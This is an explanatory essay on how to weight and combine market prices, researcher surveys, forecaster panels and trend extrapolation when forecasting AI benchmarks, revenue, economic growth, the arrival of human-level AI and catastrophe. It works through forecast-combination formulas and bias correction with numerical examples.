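Most panels have underestimated AI's test scores and revenue, while their cautious forecasts of economic growth have held up so far. Market prices, surveys of researchers and trend lines often give different answers from the panels. The table shows the record from economics and politics alongside the AI questions. Its accuracy column compares the market with the survey, poll or panel that forecast the same thing.

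| Question | Horizon | Does the traded item pay on it? | Trading | Do answers come often? | More accurate | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation | One year | Yes | Moderate, weak in crises | Monthly, but few separate years | Near tie | Both missed the 2021 surge |
| Federal Reserve's interest rate | Three to twelve months | Yes | Heavy | Regularly, but few slumps | Market | Both missed large cuts |
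| Economic data releases | Days | Yes | Light | Monthly | Near tie | Contracts overprice unlikely results |
| Political events | About three months | Yes | Light, for play money | About 100 a season | Poll with a formula, slightly | Forecasts too close to 50% |
| Transformative AI, read from bond yields | Ten to fifty years | No | Very heavy | Never yet | Unknown | Yields move for other reasons |
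| A company announces AGI | Months to years | On the claim, not the ability | Light | Almost never | Unknown | Loose wording, long waits for payment |
| AI benchmark scores | One to five years | Rarely | Light | Several a year | No market to compare | Most panels too low |

Market prices clearly beat surveys only at forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Contracts on that rate pay according to the rate itself, large institutions trade them heavily, and the Federal Reserve hints at its decisions. Contracts on data releases also pay according to the exact figure, but the surveyed economists know about as much as the traders. Every AI market lacks something the interest rate market has. Long-term bonds trade in enormous amounts, but their payments don't depend on AI. Contracts on AGI pay when a company claims to have achieved it, and few people trade them.

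The seven cases differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. The evidence on forecast horizon is better, because the geopolitical tournament used the same questions for markets and team polls. Atanasov and colleagues note that an ordinary market did worse than the team polls when the answer was months away, and about as well in the last few weeks.

### Working out the best weight

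In 1969 the economists Bates and Granger worked out how to combine two forecasts so that the result has the smallest possible error. Suppose a market's errors have variance $\sigma_m^2$, a survey's have variance $\sigma_s^2$, and neither source is too high or too low on average. The covariance $c$ measures how far the two err together, and equals the correlation between the errors times $\sigma_m \sigma_s$. The best weight on the market is then

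$$w = \frac{\sigma_s^2 - c}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_s^2 - 2c}$$

and the survey gets the rest. Suppose the market typically misses by 1.0 and the survey by 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the market's weight is (0.64 − 0.4) / (1 + 0.64 − 0.8) = 0.29. The table shows how the answer changes with the correlation.

| Correlation of the errors | Best weight on the market | Typical error with that weight | Typical error with equal weights |
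|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

At a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the market gets no weight, even though its forecasts are not much worse than the survey's. The market's errors are then the survey's errors plus unrelated noise, so it adds no information to the survey. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues give the general rule in *The forecast combination puzzle*. Both weights are positive only if the correlation is below the smaller error divided by the larger, which here is 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8.

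Above that point the formula gives the market a negative weight. If the survey forecasts 3% and the market 4%, a market weight of −0.4 produces a combined forecast of 1.4 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 2.6%, which is below both. This is risky because it depends on knowing the correlation almost exactly. If the true correlation were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the same weights would have a typical error of 0.89, which is worse than the survey alone.

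In practice, the best weight can improve very little on a half-and-half average. For one-year inflation, the figures Diercks and colleagues report for swaps and the Blue Chip survey imply a best weight of about 0.43 on the swap. That weight would have reduced the mean squared error by only about 0.003, from 3.79 for the half-and-half average.

### Errors that no weighting removes

Suppose the market's error is $b + u$ and the survey's is $b + v$, where $b$ is a mistake that both make and $u$ and $v$ are their own. The error of the combination is

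$$w(b+u) + (1-w)(b+v) = b + wu + (1-w)v$$

Because the weights add up to one, the shared mistake remains in full whatever they are. Weighting can only reduce $u$ and $v$.

In the summer of 2026, for example, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Alexander. Todd had given a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Any average of the two would have been at most 7%, but in September OpenAI's agents solved one of the problems with a computer-checked proof.

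Bates and Granger wanted to combine forecasts that fall on opposite sides of the truth. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) observe in *Forecast combinations* that this rarely happens, because forecasters mostly use similar methods and overlapping information. A less accurate source can therefore be more useful than an accurate one that repeats what the reader already has. Averaging the survey that has a typical error of 0.8 with a second, equally accurate survey gives an error of 0.78 if the two surveys' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging the first survey instead with a market that has an error of 1.0 gives an error of 0.73 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

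A simple trend line can be badly wrong, but it may be valuable because it isn't affected by forecasters' habit of expecting progress to slow down.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A plain average of forecasts often does better than one weighted by past accuracy. Graham Elliott points out that Bates and Granger noticed this in the same paper that introduced the weighting formula. Stock and Watson named it the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. The pattern has persisted as methods have improved. Wang and colleagues cite M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 data series, in which an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series.

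Claeskens and colleagues attribute the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. The formula requires the true sizes of the errors and their true correlation, but a forecaster has only estimates from past results. In the simplest case, estimating the weight raises the variance of the combined forecast by the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts.

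In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 0.29, which is 0.21 away from an equal split. An estimated weight beats equal weights only if it typically misses the best weight by less than that distance. By the usual formula for the precision of a regression, estimating the weight that precisely takes about 15 separate outcomes. Even the best weight would reduce the typical error only from 0.78 to 0.76. For the inflation forecasts, where the best weight is close to a half and the two sources nearly always err together, the same calculation requires more than a thousand separate outcomes, but the data cover only about eighteen separate years.

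*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a different explanation. It argues that in large samples, most of the uncertainty in a comparison comes from the forecasting models and hardly any from the weights. That uncertainty can keep accuracy tests from detecting even large differences between estimated and simple weights. Under either explanation, a short record is a poor reason to abandon equal weights.

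The best weights can also change. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), abrupt changes in the process being forecast are thought to make estimated weights unstable. Diercks and colleagues found that the best weight on inflation swaps fell almost to zero during and after the financial crisis, although swaps predicted inflation more accurately than the survey in most months from 2011 to 2022.

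Even with equal weights, someone has to choose which sources to include. Wang and colleagues warn that inaccurate forecasts make the average worse, and that each extra forecast adds less than the one before. A sensible procedure for AI is to leave out sources that measure something other than the outcome in question, start with equal weights on the rest, and adjust the weights only slightly. No pair of AI sources has 15 separate outcomes to compare, because related benchmarks tend to rise together.

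### Correcting a known bias

A correction can remove a shared mistake if the mistake is regular. If forecasts have been too low by 5 points on average, adding 5 points to the next one should help. But the average past miss is itself an estimate. If individual misses vary by $s$ around an average of $b$, a correction based on $n$ separate outcomes improves the forecast only if

$$n > \left(\frac{s}{b}\right)^2$$

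If forecasts miss by 5 points on average and the misses have a spread of 10, correcting for the average miss is justified only after more than four outcomes. Forecasts of AI benchmarks have had about three separate rounds of results and were too low each time. With three rounds, a correction is justified only if the average miss is more than about 0.6 times the spread.

The greater danger is correcting for a trend that has just ended. Suppose a panel expects the length of task that AI can complete to double every year, but it quadruples three years in a row. If the length is now 8 hours, the panel's next forecast is 16 hours, and doubling that to correct for its past errors gives 32. If growth then slows to a doubling, the panel's original forecast is right and the corrected one is double the actual length.

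A correction can also fail while the trend continues, if the panel has learned from its mistakes. A panel that now expects the length to quadruple will forecast 32 hours, and the old correction would raise that to 64. Todd reports having corrected the habits behind the earlier, too cautious forecasts by the end of 2025, and having forecast more accurately since. A correction also became outdated in interest rate forecasting, where an adjustment to futures prices that worked well up to 2005 made forecasts worse when economists tested it on data up to 2018.

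A partial correction is a reasonable compromise. If there is a 70% chance that the panel will again be too low by a factor of two, the best correction on a logarithmic scale is a factor of $2^{0.7} \approx 1.6$, which gives 26 hours. The correction should apply only to the kind of question where the bias appeared. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents to AI Digest's survey badly underestimated revenue but overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified and the public's concern about technology, so raising all their forecasts would have made the last two worse.

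### Rough weights for five kinds of question

The weights below are judgements. No study has estimated them, and a well-informed reader could reasonably raise or lower any of them by 20 points. The weights apply before any correction for bias.

| Question | Markets | Researcher surveys | Panels | Trend extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores within a year | 5% | 0% | 35% | 60% |
| AI company revenue and investment | 15% | 0% | 40% | 45% |
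| Growth and jobs over the next few years | 30% | 0% | 45% | 25% |
| Arrival date of human-level AI | 5% | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| Catastrophe | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Markets here include event contracts and bond and share prices. Panels include scored polls, AI forecasting systems and, for growth and jobs, the consensus of professional economists. Trend extrapolation means extending past figures by a simple rule, using multiples for quantities without a ceiling and odds for percentages.

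The exact weights matter less than they may seem to, because moving 20 points of weight from one source to another changes the combined forecast by a fifth of the gap between the two. If a panel forecasts 60% and a trend line implies 80%, the combined forecast moves by 4 points.

### Benchmark scores within a year

Trend extrapolation gets the most weight because benchmarks have past scores to extend, and forecasters who used those scores did well. AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI found in the written explanations that some respondents had reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending its past scores. Others had expected companies not to publish high scores that might worry regulators and the public.

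Markets deserve little weight because few contracts pay out based on benchmark scores, and hardly anyone trades them. Surveys of researchers come out too slowly to be useful for questions about the coming year.

The best argument for giving panels more weight is that people can spot a ceiling that trend extrapolation would miss. But respondents' median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, while the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems. On RE-Bench, some respondents forecast scores above about 1.8, the highest possible score according to the survey's own background notes. Because forecasters can miss ceilings too, a panel has an advantage only if its members examine the test itself.

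### Revenue and investment

Panels and trend lines have both been wrong about revenue, but not always in the same direction. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd. Extrapolation was also too low for 2025. Many of AI Digest's respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold.

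For 2026, however, repeating the 4.8-fold growth would have taken OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI from $30.4 billion to about $145 billion. Superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. The latest figures for those two total about $115 billion, close to the $118 billion midpoint between the forecasts. This is only one case, seen with hindsight, and the forecasts cover slightly different companies, but it illustrates why a reader might weight them almost equally.

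Investment is easier to forecast than revenue because large companies announce their spending plans in advance and analysts build forecasts on those plans. Trend extrapolation therefore deserves less weight for investment.

Market prices could deserve more weight if there were contracts that paid out based on a company's revenue, because these would attract employees and investors, who often know the revenue before the public does. For now, the available prices mostly reflect a company's total value, which depends on profits many years ahead. If one weight had to change today, the best choice would be to reduce the trend's. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue growth was stagnating, and a trend line is least reliable just after growth has changed.

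### Growth and jobs

Markets get more weight here than on any other AI question, because their contracts pay out directly on official figures. Kalshi lists contracts on economic growth, recessions, payrolls and unemployment. Diercks and colleagues found that Kalshi's average forecast for US growth in 2025 stayed very close to that of the New York Fed's survey of financial firms, and both fell by nearly one percentage point during the year. When two sources agree this closely, weighting them equally gives almost the same forecast as any other weighting.

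A market can still add detail. On 3 July 2025, Kalshi's prices implied a nearly 40% chance that growth would be below 1% that year. The Blue Chip consensus was a single figure of 1.4%, close to the middle of Kalshi's distribution, but it did not show the risk on either side.

The trend gets a quarter of the weight because AI has had no large effect on growth or employment yet, and assuming little change has been right. But a trend line would be the last source to show that AI had begun to change the economy, and economists revise their forecasts slowly. Kalshi's prices react within hours, so it makes sense to give markets more weight once unemployment or growth starts to behave unusually, while allowing for Kalshi's tendency to overprice unlikely outcomes.

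These weights apply to forecasts for the next few years. Forecasts over decades depend mainly on what very capable AI would do to the economy, and no source has a track record of predicting that.

### The arrival of human-level AI

Nobody has a track record on this question, so the weights start equal and then fall for sources with known defects. Event contracts mostly pay when a company claims to have built AGI, and bond yields may fall or rise on good news about AI. Surveys of researchers appear years apart, and the wording of a question can shift the answer by more than a decade. Panels define the event more carefully, but their forecasts depend heavily on who the members are. Sempere notes that one group of accomplished forecasters, Samotsvety, expected much more from AI than the superforecasters chosen by the Forecasting Research Institute did.

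Combining the sources' probabilities for a given year is better than combining their dates, because a source may give a real chance that human-level AI never arrives. Suppose the four sources give these chances that it arrives by 2040: contracts 60%, researchers 40%, a panel 30% and a trend line 80%. The weights in the table give a combined chance of 51%, and equal weights give 52.5%. That 1.5-point difference is small compared with the 50-point gap between the panel and the trend line.

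One weakness of trend extrapolation is that someone has to decide what task length or test score counts as human-level AI, and that decision can move the date by years. Sempere also quotes a review of past futurists by Dan Luu, which found that people who applied one favourite idea, such as Moore's law, to every question usually forecast badly. The accurate ones knew their subject deeply and studied their own mistakes. On that evidence, the weight given to trend extrapolation should go instead to a few specialists with good records.

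The recent record, however, supports giving more weight to forecasts that extend the trend. Panels and researchers have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, while Todd estimates that AI has moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 80% of that pace, a year of the scenario's developments takes 15 months. If that continues, trend forecasts will be closer than most panels' forecasts.

### Catastrophe

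Markets and trends deserve no weight on whether AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Nobody could collect on a contract, bond yields don't clearly rise with the risk, and there are no past cases to extrapolate from. The remaining sources are researchers and forecaster panels, and we have no reason from their records to trust one more than the other. In the 2022 tournament, people who forecast short-term questions accurately were no more or less worried about catastrophe than people who forecast them poorly.

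How a reader averages forecasts matters more than the weight each one gets. If one group gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is 1%. The ordinary average suits a reader who thinks one group is right but can't tell which, and the geometric mean suits one who thinks both groups see part of the evidence and err by similar multiples.

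There is a good case for giving panels more than half the weight, because their members spend longer on the question and survey answers can change enormously with the wording. But longer thought hasn't yet produced measurably more reliable answers.

Some evidence also supports correcting both groups' forecasts upwards. AI Digest's respondents thought it unlikely that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025, but it did. Epoch AI links this to a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological tasks. However, this evidence is about dangerous abilities, and a catastrophe also requires safeguards to fail and either a person to use those abilities or the AI itself to act.

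### Whether results from economics apply to AI

Inflation and interest rates have decades of data behind them, and human-level AI has no precedent, so a critic can argue that results from economics don't apply to AI. Sempere's more precise version of this objection is that rules for updating beliefs work only if the truth is among the possibilities a forecaster considers, and for AI it may not be. Forecasters may also have learned habits that suit slow technological change, such as expecting things to take longer than people think. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", although some experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a special problem.

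One argument for applying the economic studies to AI is that they describe errors these sources make on any subject. Traders demand payment for risk and delay, survey respondents revise too little, and people who learn from the same history make the same mistakes. Several of these patterns have appeared in AI forecasts. Panels' long-range views barely moved after AI reached milestones years earlier than they had forecast, contracts that settle far in the future can stay overpriced because correcting the price isn't profitable, and most groups underestimated progress on the same benchmarks.

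The reply is only partly right, because how people err depends on what they are forecasting. Treating most of a surprise as temporary works well for inflation, since a central bank is trying to bring it back to 2%. Nothing similar pulls benchmark scores back. In Bauer's test, always forecasting 2.3% inflation was nearly as accurate as the professional surveys. The equivalent forecast for FrontierMath, that the score would stay at 19%, would have been off by 75 points within a year and a half.

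Rankings and error sizes from economics don't carry over to AI. The arithmetic of combining forecasts does, because it doesn't depend on the subject, and so do the effects of delay and settlement rules on prices. One economic case resembles AI more closely: the four-decade fall in interest rates, when market and survey forecasts were both too high for most of that time. On a question without precedent, sources may agree only because they rely on the same past.

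Sempere doesn't conclude that people should give up on forecasting AI. Sempere thinks the obvious alternative, writing scenarios, could be worse, because scenario writers may assume even more strongly that they know the shape of what is coming.
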